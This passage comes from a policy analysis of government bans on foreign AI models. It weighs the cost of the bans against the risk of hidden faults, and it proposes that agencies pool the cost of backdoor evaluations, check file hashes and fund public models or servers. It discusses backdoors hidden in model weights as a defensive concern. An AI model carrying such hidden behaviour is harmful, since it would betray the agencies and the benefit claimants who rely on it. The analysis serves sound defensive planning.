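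Bans can also leave agencies with costlier or weaker tools. For the example agency, quality matters more than price, because its token bill is small with either country's models. Suppose a banned model saves 20 minutes a file and the best permitted one saves 18. Over three years, losing two minutes a file costs $240,000. With $40 million at stake, the ban covers that cost if the permitted model's chance of a serious hidden fault is at least 0.6 percentage points lower than the banned model's. If officials check refusals and only $2 million is at stake, the gap must be at least 12 points.

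Good limits on use therefore weaken the argument for banning a model that an agency runs itself. They have less effect on the argument for banning a foreign hosted service, because human checking cannot recover a case file that has already been sent to it. A sensible exception process would treat the two differently. The DeepSeek order allows agencies to propose other ways to reduce the risk, so CISA could already approve an isolated copy of the model. Whether it has done so is not public.

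### Sharing the cost

Many small agencies need the same checks, so it makes sense to share them. A $500,000 evaluation by specialists, with several of the backdoor tests described earlier, would be too expensive for one agency, but a hundred agencies could split it for $5,000 each. The testers could publish the hash of the exact file they examined, so that each agency could confirm it had downloaded the same one. Each agency would still need to run a short test after fine-tuning. The testers should also examine at least two unrelated base models, because if they approve only one, all hundred agencies may choose it and be exposed to any backdoor the tests missed.

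CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already do some of this testing, but they concentrate on national security and hacking ability. An agency that handles benefits would learn more from tests of whether models leave complaints out of summaries or treat people of some nationalities differently. Agencies could write such tests together without sharing real case files.

A more ambitious option is for governments to fund open models, and the House committees leaned towards this when they called for an American alternative. Renting enough chips to train a model like the larger Apertus would cost about $12 million, or $120,000 each if a hundred agencies split the bill, not counting staff and failed runs. But if the public model saved 18 minutes a file instead of 20, each agency would lose $240,000 of staff time over three years, twice its share of the chip rental. A public model is therefore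 most attractive for tasks it does nearly as well as the alternatives, possibly including summarising in several languages.

For other work, governments might achieve more by spending the same money on secure public servers for existing open-weight models. Small agencies could then keep their files away from both the developer and commercial hosts without running their own hardware. This would not remove any hidden behaviour in the weights. Public programmes can also lose their funding, so an agency that relies on one still needs a tested substitute.
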